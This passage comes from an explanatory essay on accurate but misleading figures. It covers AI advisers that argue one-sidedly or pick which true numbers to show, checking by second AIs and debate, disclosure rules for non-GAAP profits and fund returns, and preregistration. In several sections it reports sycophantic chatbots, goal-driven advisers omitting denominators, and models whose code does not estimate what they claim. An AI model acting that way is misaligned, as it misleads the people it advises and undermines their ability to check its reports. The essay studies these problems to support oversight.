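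A slanted adviser can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices in 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet on average people moved away from their leaning. Compared with having no chat, using the chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made people more accurate in tasks with a right answer.

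The gap probably narrowed because even a one-sided chatbot told people things they had not considered. A version with a stronger slant narrowed it by less. Most experts (82%) had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. But this chatbot's slant matched each user's opinion, whereas an adviser working for the maker of system A would push every official towards A. The gap between officials could then stay the same while all of them moved.

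Such an adviser could also search for the wording that works best. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) model this in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, using the example of a clothing brand that chooses a slogan and a discount. In their model, the slogan sets the buyer's initial belief about a product, and the buyer updates that belief by Bayes' rule after seeing the discount.

Suppose a shopper buys a jacket only if the chance that it is well made exceeds 50%, and well-made jackets are discounted twice as often as poor ones. If the shopper starts at 30%, a discount raises the chance to 46% and the shopper doesn't buy. If a slogan has already raised the starting belief to 40%, the same discount raises it to 57% and the shopper buys. A discount leads to a sale only when the starting belief is above one-third, so a small error in predicting the slogan's effect can lose the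 sale. Dütting and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal framing is computationally hard in general when the rule for revealing information is fixed, and that choosing the framing and the rule together is easier. By analogy, an adviser that controls both the wording and which figures appear should find it easier to steer a reader than one that controls only the wording.

They then had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 search for effective slogans. Language models also played the buyers, so the results don't show that the chosen slogans would work on people.

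### Asking the adviser for more

A common reply to the argument is that the official can ask for other figures. Someone who reads that system A had 25% fewer incidents per task can ask for the rate per hour and the raw counts, and an adviser that may not lie must give them correctly or decline. This is an advantage over a printed leaflet. A warning may also make people more likely to ask. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a short notice that AI systems may present information selectively, and found that it offered some protection.

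But the official has to know what to ask for, and nothing in the summary about tasks suggests that anybody recorded the hours. Decision-makers interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) reported using AI to summarise unfamiliar topics, where they are least likely to notice a missing denominator.

People are also poor at recognising a bad adviser unless they learn how its advice turned out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When they saw the correct answer after each question, a reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the reliable adviser had no advantage (38% against 48%). An official who chooses system B gets very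 little feedback, because incidents are rare and nobody sees how many system A would have had.

Asking an AI adviser to explain itself may not help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted students' grades or adults' incomes with help from an AI. Written explanations made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

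The official could instead tell the adviser to include any context that matters. An adviser without a goal of its own would probably do this well, and the chatbot in the sycophancy experiment helped people even though it was slanted. But an adviser with a goal would also choose which context to include. For example, "The gap is only 1 incident in 100,000 tasks" is accurate and relevant, and it favours system B.

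### Checking by a second AI

A second AI that has the table can calculate both rates in seconds and point out that the first adviser gave only one. Such systems already exist for medical summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) compares a summary of a hospital stay with the patient's full record to find important facts the summary left out. In a review of 25 stays, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two doctors confirmed as clinically meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied entirely on a language model. Each check cost 3 to 13 cents.

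Omissions are harder to find than false statements because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to verify. Its method compares how strongly a model's support for a summary depends on a given fact in the source. Given one summary that covers a fact and one that omits it, the method ranked them correctly about 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models struggled to identify missing passages, and did worse when less was missing. This suggests that models might not notice when a report omits a single denominator, although newer models may do better.

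These checks depend on access to the source data. If the second AI receives only the sentence about incidents per task, it can ask about hours but can't calculate the rate per hour. Even the full table may not be enough if the first adviser compiled it. If that adviser counted only incidents that stopped a task, or began the count just after a bad month for its preferred system, the second AI would use the same numbers and confirm the same rates. AI reviewers missed the bias in the immigration analyses for a similar reason. The official therefore needs to get the original logs to the second AI without going through the first adviser.

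Access to code can also reveal that a figure does not measure what its label claims. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked models to write programs that predict risk, for example in child welfare cases. Some responses claimed to estimate the risk if officials took no action, but their code estimated the risk under the decisions officials had actually made. When the request included some context about the decision, such misleading claims appeared in 8.1% of responses from an initial group of models and 0.15% of responses from a set of frontier models. These claims were false rather than selective, but a reader could not have known that without the code.

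The second AI could also argue with the first in front of the official. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared people who judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing two opposing AIs with people who had heard only one. Those who heard both were more accurate, and fewer abandoned a correct view. Opposition becomes more important as the adviser becomes more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which a single AI argued for an answer that was right only half the time. As the AI became more capable, judges agreed with it more and became less accurate.

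It is less clear whether another AI can replace the official as judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that adding a critic helped weaker models judge a stronger model's answers, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a benefit only for people. Whether the judge is a person or an AI, the opposing AI can mention the hours only if it knows about them. If both AIs learned from the same kind of ratings, they might also leave out the same unwelcome facts.

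Corrections can work well once somebody has found the problem. In the conspiracy experiments, a model that was free to lie made false claims, and a second conversation rebutting them lowered belief to below its starting level. The summary about system A contains no false claim to rebut, so a correction would have to supply the missing rate and explain why it matters.

### Officials and managers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether officials or managers make different choices when an AI adviser selects among true figures. In one of the closest studies, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), online participants played city managers and made forecasts with advice from AI systems or a human expert. The study tested how much they relied on each source, but not how the source framed its figures. Another, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025),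 found that AI improved the quality of public-sector work by 17% and its speed by 34%, but did not examine framing or the decisions that followed.

Officials might resist a slanted summary better than the public does, because they have colleagues, procedures and some knowledge of the subject. But they might do no better, just as doctors did no better than patients when they read about a drug that cut deaths by a third. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning officials to see the record of systems A and B as a summary per task, a summary per hour or the full table, then counting how many choose each system. They could repeat the test with an adviser that officials can question, to see whether officials ask for the missing hours.

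## Rules against accurate but misleading numbers

An official who sees only system A's incidents per task could suspect that its record per hour is worse. If every reader were this suspicious, presenters would gain little by choosing favorable figures, and rules against doing so would hardly matter. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of this argument in 1981.

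Suppose each company sells a product with a quality score from 1 to 5, and all scores are equally common. A company can publish its score or stay silent, but can't publish a false one. If every company stayed silent, buyers would expect the average score, 3, so companies scoring 4 or 5 would do better by publishing. Once they publish, buyers expect a silent company to score 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. Companies scoring 3 then publish too, which lowers the expected score of a silent company to 1.5, so companies scoring 2 also publish. Any company still silent must score 1, so buyers know every score even without a law requiring disclosure.

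The argument assumes that publishing costs almost nothing, that buyers know each company has a score, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence. If buyers treat a silent company as average, companies scoring 1 or 2 will stay silent, and buyers will overestimate them by 1.5 points on average. Likewise, a fully sceptical patient who read only that a drug "halves the risk of death" would assume a tiny baseline risk, but a patient who has never heard of baseline risk won't notice that it is missing.

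In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested the argument with a laboratory game in which senders knew something that receivers did not. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who expected to benefit from silence used it more. Patients and investors seldom get feedback that would teach them to be warier. A column on the economics website VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

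### Advertised winners

Investors make a similar mistake with advertisements for mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy shares or bonds. A large company may run dozens of funds and advertise only a few. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median advertised fund ranked in the 79th percentile or higher for performance.

A fund can build a winning record by luck alone. Suppose a company runs 30 funds, and each has an independent 50% chance of beating the market in any year. A given fund has a 1 in 32 chance of beating it five years in a row, but the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is 1 − (31/32)³⁰, or 61%. If one does, the company can truthfully advertise a fund that has beaten the market every year for five years.

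In one of Koehler and Mercer's experiments, people saw an advertisement for two successful funds from an invented company. Some read that the company ran only those two, while others read nothing about how many it ran. The two groups thought equally well of the company and were equally willing to invest in its next fund. Both financial professionals and novices overlooked the possibility that the company might have advertised only its best funds.

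Another experiment described in Taha's *Selling the Outlier* (2015) used Fidelity, a well-known fund company. All but one of the participants agreed that Fidelity probably advertises funds with better-than-average records. Yet people who saw only the advertisement expected more from a new Fidelity fund than people who also read a reminder that Fidelity ran 30 growth funds. Participants knew that Fidelity chose which funds to advertise, but they didn't allow for this unless they were reminded of the other funds.

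Taha also describes the problem outside finance. In an experiment for the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, participants saw advertisements for a weight-loss product. When the advertisement quoted users who had lost 24 to 36 pounds, 67% of participants believed new users could expect to lose at least 20. When it quoted losses of 48 to 72 pounds, 39% believed new users could expect to lose at least 40. In both cases, many participants took a handful of selected users as typical.

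### Profits that leave out costs

American companies must calculate their profits under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, or GAAP. Many also publish non-GAAP measures, which they adjust by including or excluding items in ways that GAAP does not. An adjustment can turn a loss into a profit, as in this invented company's accounts.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Wages, rent and other running costs | −92 |
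| Staff pay in company shares | −8 |
| Cost of closing offices | −5 |
| **Profit under GAAP** | **−5** |
| Add back pay in shares | +8 |
| Add back office closures | +5 |
| **Adjusted profit** | **8** |

Some adjustments help investors. If the company has closed offices once and will not do so again, leaving out the $5 million gives a better idea of next year's profit. But if it closes offices every other year, the adjusted figure leaves out a normal cost of the business. Pay in shares uses no cash, but it gives staff part of the company at the existing shareholders' expense.

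The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted rules on non-GAAP measures in 2003. Congress had ordered the rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, according to Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC’s Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics*. Under the SEC's *Regulation G* (2003), a company that publishes a non-GAAP measure must also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation showing the steps between them. The company in the example would have to publish the $5 million loss and both amounts it added back.

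A separate rule requires companies to present the GAAP figure at least as prominently as the adjusted figure in official filings and earnings releases. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff interpretations last updated in December 2022, gives examples of breaches. A company breaks the rule if it puts the adjusted figure first, prints it in larger type, or charts it without an equally prominent chart of the GAAP figure. It also can't call its adjusted profit "record performance" without describing the GAAP result just as prominently.

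The staff also explain when the adjustments themselves may mislead.

- Recurring costs. Leaving out normal, recurring cash expenses of running the business can mislead. The staff count an operating expense as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals, so office closures every other year would probably qualify. Pay in shares escapes this example because it is not a cash expense.
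- Inconsistent adjustments. A company may break the rules if it removes a cost this year but left a similar one in last year, unless it discloses and explains the change. It may also break them by removing one-off losses while keeping one-off gains.
- Individually tailored accounting. A company that collects a year's subscription in advance can't necessarily count it all as revenue at once if GAAP spreads it over the year.

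In the staff's view, a measure can be so misleading that no amount of detail about each adjustment would correct the problem. The only remedy is then to stop using the measure.

On 26 December 2018, the SEC fined ADT, a home security company, $100,000 in what the law firm Pillsbury identifies as the first penalty under the equal-prominence rule. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Sanctions ADT Over Non-GAAP Financial Measures in Earnings Releases* (2019), two of ADT's earnings releases emphasised an adjusted profit figure and gave the comparable GAAP figures only later and much less prominently. ADT settled without admitting or denying the findings. The fine was tiny for a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue, so any deterrent effect probably came from the publicity and the prospect of further action.

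### Adjusted profits in audited accounts

Most countries outside the United States use International Financial Reporting Standards. A new standard, IFRS 18, will require companies to include some adjusted profit figures in the notes to their accounts. Auditors will have to check these figures, according to FM magazine's *New IFRS standard aims to improve corporate reporting*. The standard takes effect for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. BDO's *The European Union endorses IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2026) reports that the EU endorsed it on 13 February 2026. Companies whose financial year is the calendar year will first apply it in their 2027 accounts, including any half-year accounts, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

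The standard applies to what it calls management-defined performance measures. *Reshaping performance* (2026), by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, describes these as subtotals of income and expenses that accounting standards do not already specify and that a company uses in public to convey management's view of its performance. A single note must explain, for each measure, why management finds it useful, how the company calculates it, and how it reconciles with the nearest standard figure. The note must also warn that other companies may use the same label for something different.

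IFRS 18 also defines operating profit, which companies have until now calculated differently. Some include their share of the profits of businesses they partly own, which the new standard will move to a separate investing category. A common definition may help investors compare companies more than the notes will, because they won't need to read each company's reconciliation. But management can still choose its own adjustments, and measures it mentions only in speeches or on social media fall outside the requirement.

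### How fund returns flatter

An investment company can make its funds look better by choosing which period to advertise. Suppose a fund returns −10%, 2%, 1%, 4% and 25% in five successive years. The company could truthfully advertise the final year's 25% return, although an investor who held the fund for all five years earned only 3.8% a year.

Closing unsuccessful funds also improves a company's record. If its four funds return 10%, 7%, 3% and 0%, the average is 5%. If it closes the two worst, the average for the surviving funds is 8.5%. *Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) cites evidence that companies also start several new funds quietly, discard those that do badly and promote the rest to clients.

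Finally, an advertisement can give returns before fees, known as gross returns, instead of the net returns that investors receive. A $10,000 investment that grows by 6% a year becomes about $32,100 after 20 years. If an annual fee lowers the growth to 4.5%, it becomes about $24,100.

American rules cover periods and fees more thoroughly than closed funds. An advertisement that gives a share fund's past returns must include its average annual return over the last one, five and ten years. According to Taha, the SEC originally said this would show how a fund had served investors over different lengths of time and how much its returns varied, and did not mention stopping firms from choosing flattering periods. It addressed that problem in 2003, when it required advertisements with older figures to tell investors where to find returns up to the latest month-end. Some firms wanted an exemption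 for advertisements with figures more recent than the month-end. The SEC refused, because a company could then pick whichever day made its fund look best.

Investment advisers have a similar rule. The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), a set of staff answers without legal force, says an adviser who advertises gross returns must also give net returns for the same period, calculated by the same method. Except for private funds, the advertisement must show returns over one, five and ten years with equal prominence, or over the portfolio's whole life if that is shorter.

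Without the requirement to use the same method, net returns can look higher than gross ones. Suppose a private fund borrows $100 to buy part of a company. A year later it collects $105 from its investors to repay the loan with interest, and a year after that it sells its holding for $144. The gross return, measured from the date of purchase, is 20% a year. If the investors receive $138 after fees, their net return, measured from the date they paid, is 31%. In February 2024 the staff said that advertising two such figures together would break the rule, because they start from different dates and only one includes the effect of the loan.

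### The 2025 and 2026 changes

In March 2025 the SEC's staff relaxed the requirement for extracts, which are one or more investments taken from a larger portfolio. An adviser can now advertise an extract's gross return without its net return if the advertisement labels the return as gross and also gives the whole portfolio's gross and net returns. The portfolio's returns must be at least as prominent as the extract's return, be easy to compare with it, and cover the extract's entire period.

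This is sensible for fees, because an adviser usually charges for the whole portfolio, and attributing part of the fee to one investment requires some arbitrary choices. But an adviser will tend to choose its best investments as extracts, and can now report them over a single period it chooses, as long as it discloses the dates. The portfolio's figures may also appear on a different page. Koehler and Mercer's results suggest that some readers will give the successful investment too much weight even when the whole portfolio's return is available.

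The January 2026 guidance concerns advisers who will charge new clients more than they charged past ones. Suppose a portfolio earned 8% before fees and its clients paid 0.2%, while new clients will pay 1%. The net return of 7.8% is accurate, but a new client would have earned 7%. When the SEC adopted the rule, it wrote in a footnote that such an adviser must use the higher fee. The staff now say that using the actual fee is not always a breach, depending on circumstances such as what else the advertisement discloses, and that advisers may show the effect of the difference in various ways. This gives advisers more freedom, but it makes investors more dependent on reading and applying an explanation, whereas requiring the higher fee would have shown them the 7% directly.

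### Warnings about past performance

American fund advertisements carry a warning that past performance does not guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha tested this warning in *Worthless Warnings?* (2010) because investors flock to funds with high past returns, even though those returns have little if any connection with future returns. According to Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, the study found that the standard warning did not help people choose funds with lower fees, and that stronger wording was necessary.

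Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) similarly concluded in *Fooled by Success* that the standard warning does not stop people from chasing returns. In their first experiment, 167 people imagined investing $1,000 in one of two funds with the same average return. One fund's returns had risen steadily over 4, 7 or 11 quarters, and the other's had no pattern. Only some of the participants saw the warning. With about 30 people in each group, this experiment alone could have missed a modest benefit from the warning, but further experiments supported the conclusion. People understood the warning but misapplied it. A stronger and less ambiguous version reduced their preference for funds with long runs of success.

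Weiss-Cohen and colleagues ran a larger test in which 1,600 people chose 60 times between two simulated funds and earned bonuses based on the returns. The funds differed only in their fees and in random monthly variation, so the cheaper one was always the better choice. Some people saw no warning and others saw the standard warning. In two of the three experiments, a third group read that some people rely on past performance but "funds with low fees have the highest future results".

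| Participants and type of fund | Chose the cheaper fund, no warning | Standard warning | Warning about fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced investors, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Experienced investors, actively managed funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| People who had never bought shares, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The standard warning made no significant difference overall, and people with little financial knowledge chose the cheaper fund less often when they saw it. The warning about fees helped much more, especially among people without experience. But it made the choice between two funds almost obvious, and it would probably help less with a choice among thousands of real funds with different risks.

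The results suggest that a warning should include advice on what to do as well as what to distrust. Readers can also accept that "past performance does not guarantee future results" and still believe that past performance is a good guide, since few good guides are always right.

Showing the fee beside the return may not be enough either. Taha cites evidence that investors give far more weight to a fund's past returns than to its fees, even when an advertisement makes the fees easy to see. This is a good reason to require net returns, which include the effect of fees even if the reader ignores them.

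### Public challenges in the UK

When someone uses official figures in a misleading way, the Office for Statistics Regulation can publish a statement or letter explaining what is wrong, as it did when it examined Rishi Sunak's claim that debt was falling. It does not prescribe which figures politicians should quote. It cannot fine anyone, so it relies on journalists and opponents to take up its criticism.

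During the 2024 election campaign, the Conservative Party claimed that Labour's plans would cost each working household £2,000 in extra tax. The party had estimated a funding gap of £38.5 billion in Labour's plans and divided it by 18.4 million households. Labour rejected the estimate itself. The statistics regulator objected that people who heard the claim had no way of knowing that the £2,000 was a total over four years. Anyone who took it as an annual cost would have thought the yearly tax increase was four times what the party had estimated.

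The regulator needed no existing rule about tax claims and responded within days, while voters could still use the correction. But Conservative politicians kept using the figure, whereas an American company that buried its GAAP loss would risk a fine. A public challenge can address any choice of figure or wording, while the SEC's detailed rules on fund returns work only because regulators knew which tricks to expect. The SEC also has general bans on misleading measures and advertisements for cases its detailed rules miss.

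### Do the rules work?

Most of the financial rules let presenters keep their preferred figure but require them to put a standard one beside it. Experiments show fairly clearly that readers need this help, but there is much less evidence on whether these particular rules provide it. None of the experiments described here compared investors who saw a GAAP loss first with investors who saw an adjusted profit first, or tested the March 2025 conditions for extracts. Adding a standard figure may not be enough, since earlier evidence on risk figures shows that a relative risk reduction can still sway people when the absolute figures appear next to it.

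The rules also have drawbacks. ESMA warns that IFRS 18 may require companies to change their computer systems, collect more detailed data and recalculate their 2026 figures for comparison. The new profit categories may also affect loan conditions and managers' bonuses that depend on the old ones. Strict rules can also make reporting less clear. The SEC's staff accepted in March 2025 that some portfolio statistics might be impossible to calculate after fees, or that the results might confuse readers more than help them.

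Taha argues that disclosure cannot stop advertisements of unusually good results from deceiving people, and that regulators should seriously consider banning such advertisements. The case for a ban is fairly strong for past fund returns, which predict future returns so poorly that investors would lose hardly any useful information. It is weaker for adjusted profits, because an investor may have a good reason to want a figure that excludes a one-off cost.

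A less drastic option would be to make fund companies state how many similar funds they run, including those that have closed, and how the advertised one ranks among them. The reminder about Fidelity's 30 funds suggests that this could work. It would also fill a gap in the present rules, which fix the periods for which a company must report a fund's returns but let it choose which fund to advertise after seeing the results. Preregistration tries to stop scientists from choosing what to report in the same way.

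## Preregistration and fixed reporting templates

Preregistration means recording hypotheses and an analysis plan before seeing the results. It limits which analysis a presenter can present as the main one. A reporting template is a fixed list of figures that must appear in a set form, whatever the results, so it limits how the presenter shows that analysis. Neither is enough alone, because a drug company could preregister its trial and still advertise only "50% fewer deaths", or use a template and fill it with the most flattering of eight analyses.

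### Analysis plans and registered reports

For a drug trial, preregistration works like this:

1. The researchers write down the main outcome, when they will measure it, whom they will include and which statistical method they will use.
2. They deposit the plan in a public registry, such as the American site ClinicalTrials.gov, which records the date.
3. They collect the data and run the planned analysis.
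4. They report its result, whatever it is, and label any other analysis as unplanned.
5. Editors and readers compare the article with the plan.

In the earlier example of eight analyses, a plan to include every patient and every death would have produced a main result of at most 12%, instead of the 45% that the manufacturer could advertise.

A preregistered plan doesn't help readers if no journal will publish a disappointing result. In a registered report, reviewers assess the introduction and methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal then promises to publish the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan. This gives the researchers much less reason to search for a significant result.

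### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, while all of the later ones were.

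Twelve of the later trials also found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, almost as high a share as before 2000.

A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that registration caused the drop, because other things changed around the same time. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more involved in designing and running trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a change in placebo use, because the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after).

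Many of the early trials on their list measured blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries, which may be easier to improve than the death rate. But among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, the share reporting a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 early trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

The dates of the trials are a bigger problem. Twelve of the 25 later trials received funding before 1997, the year the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov passed, so they could not have registered there before they began. They may still have declared their main outcome before anyone analysed the data, but the study doesn't establish this.

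### Positive results in registered reports

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis, since nobody assigned researchers to a format at random. Someone who doubts a famous finding has a good reason to choose a registered report, because the journal will publish the study even if it doesn't replicate the finding. Scheel and colleagues therefore describe reduced bias as a plausible but unproven reason for the gap.

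The 96% looks suspicious even without a comparison. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. If every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of the results would be positive. By contrast, 44% is about what honest reporting would produce if 52% of the hypotheses were true and the rest gave false positives 5% of the time:

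0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 5% = 44%

### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Registering a study and planning its analysis are separate steps in economics, because the American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information and makes a detailed analysis plan optional. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) compared the two steps using 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 reported preregistered trials, and 44 of those had a detailed plan.

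One method Brodeur and colleagues used, the caliper test, counts results just above and just below the threshold for significance, a Z-statistic of 1.96 (p = 0.05). Without p-hacking or a preference among journals for significant results, the two counts should be similar, so a surplus just above 1.96 suggests that one or both occurred. The researchers found no evidence that registration alone reduced these problems, but registration with a detailed plan was associated with fewer signs of them near the threshold.

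This comparison has the same weakness as the one in psychology, because researchers who volunteer a detailed plan may be more careful anyway. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory. They also defined preregistration loosely, counting any trial registered before its end date. Only 29 articles would have qualified if they had required registration by the start of the trial.

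Fang and Humphreys (2015) found no change in the pattern of p-values near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration, but Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements reduced drug trials' bias towards the sponsor's product. Overall, the evidence supports detailed plans more strongly than registration alone.

### Vague plans and switched outcomes

A plan to "test whether the drug improves health" would permit almost any analysis, whereas a plan to "compare deaths from any cause after five years, among everyone assigned to each group" would permit far fewer. Even a precise plan has little effect if researchers depart from it and nobody notices.

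In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the trial's original protocol or, if that was unavailable, its registry entry.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with an undeclared discrepancy | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Planned main outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
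| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without a declaration | 365, or 5.4 per trial |

The 87% comes from a strict measure, since the average trial had 12 planned secondary outcomes and leaving out one was enough to count as a discrepancy. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) left out at least one planned main outcome entirely.

Researchers may change their outcomes for good reasons, and the audit counted a change as correct if the article declared it. The audit did not assess whether undeclared changes made the treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half the trials examined.

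They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting rules that the trials had broken. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, which few readers can spare.

### CONSORT

CONSORT is the guideline for reports of randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current edition, a checklist of 30 essential items. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as death, a report must give both the absolute and the relative effect. It must also give the result for each group and a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval.

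The 2025 edition also requires authors to say where readers can find the protocol and statistical plan, declare important changes and give reasons for them, and distinguish planned analyses from those added later.

Few trial reports follow the advice to give both relative and absolute effects. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did so. In *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, 8% of trials gave both with confidence intervals. The second paper suggests that journals should either enforce the advice or relax it, because the event rate in each group plus one measure of effect is arguably enough for readers. It is enough for those who can subtract one rate from the other, but many patients can't or won't do that.

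Journals that endorse CONSORT seem to publish better trial reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 16,604 trials, in which reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 items. They accept that this doesn't prove endorsement improves reporting, since better-run journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT.

CONSORT specifies what a trial report should contain but lets authors put each item anywhere in the article. They can therefore comply while writing "halves the risk of death" in the abstract and putting the absolute difference in a table several pages later.

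### Summary-of-findings tables and drug facts boxes

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, uses a stricter format. Its summary-of-findings table has a row for each of the most important outcomes, usually no more than seven, including harms as well as benefits. Each row gives the risk without the treatment, the risk with it, the relative effect, the number of people studied and a rating of how certain the evidence is. Reviewers often calculate the risk with treatment by multiplying a baseline risk by the relative risk, so the absolute benefit depends on which baseline they choose.

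The drug facts box is a one-page reporting template for patients, consisting mainly of a table of the chances of various outcomes with and without the drug. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, take the figures mainly from the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval reviews. Their box for Abilify, as an additional treatment for depression, reported that patients taking it improved by an average of 3 points more on a 60-point scale than those taking a placebo. Akathisia, a severe restlessness, was 21 percentage points more common with Abilify.

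Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch tested the box in two national randomised trials in 2009. Participants saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs in one trial and for two drugs to prevent heart disease in the other. Some also saw a facts box for each drug, while the control group saw the standard small print. Wiencke reports the results on understanding in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*.

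| Result | With facts boxes | With standard small print |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew that it was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Knew how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

In the control group of the heart disease trial, 65% of people overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold.

The boxes almost certainly caused these improvements, because the trials assigned participants at random. But the small print contained no figures on how well the drugs worked, so the trials mainly show that people do better with those figures than without them. They don't show whether a box works better than the same numbers in a paragraph.

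Two later trials, each with 2,944 participants, tested details of the design. Percentages alone worked as well as percentages with counts, and sometimes better. A short explanation of the uncertainties of new drugs raised the share of participants who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%. Schwartz and Woloshin disclosed a financial interest in the subject as co-founders of a company, Informulary.

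### A template for the trial that halved deaths

A short template for the imaginary drug trial could combine these ideas. Suppose the trial lasted five years, and 10 treated patients and no untreated patients had the serious side effect.

| Required entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The drug against no treatment |
| People and period | 20,000 people, half of them treated, for five years |
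| Main outcome, chosen in advance | Death from any cause |
| Deaths without the drug | 20 of 10,000 (2 per 1,000) |
| Deaths with the drug | 10 of 10,000 (1 per 1,000) |
| Absolute difference | 1 fewer per 1,000 (95% confidence interval: about 2 fewer to 0.1 more) |
| Relative risk | 0.5 (95% confidence interval: 0.23 to 1.07) |
| Serious side effect | 1 more per 1,000 (95% confidence interval: about 0.4 to 2 more) |
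| Changes from the plan | None |

Unlike the leaflet that advertised "Halves the risk of death", the template puts the benefit and the harm on the same scale and requires a measure of uncertainty. That measure shows that the trial did not establish that the drug saves lives, because chance could plausibly explain a gap of ten deaths. The evidence for the side effect is stronger, although the two effects look equally large.

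### Preregistering an AI analysis

When an AI agent analyses the data, its instructions are part of the method. A preregistered AI analysis would therefore need more steps.

1. The presenter publishes a specification, which names the dataset, the quantity to estimate and the rules for excluding data.
2. The presenter publishes the full prompts, including any persona, and names the exact model and its settings.
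3. The plan states how many times the agent will run and how the presenter will combine the results.
4. After the runs, the presenter publishes every log, including those of failed and abandoned runs.

The presenter can commit to releasing the logs before they exist, which matters because reviewers who see only a summary can miss an agent's bias, as happened with the immigration analyses. Fixing the number of runs and promising to report them all prevents the presenter from repeating a request until one run gives the preferred answer and then showing only that run. The plan could also commit the agent to a multiverse analysis.

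When analysis takes little effort, a presenter could try dozens of prompts in private and then preregister the one that worked. Human researchers who use existing data face the same suspicion. Brodeur and colleagues registered a plan for their own study after collecting the test results, and they described the study as exploratory because they could not prove they had posted the plan before analysing anything.

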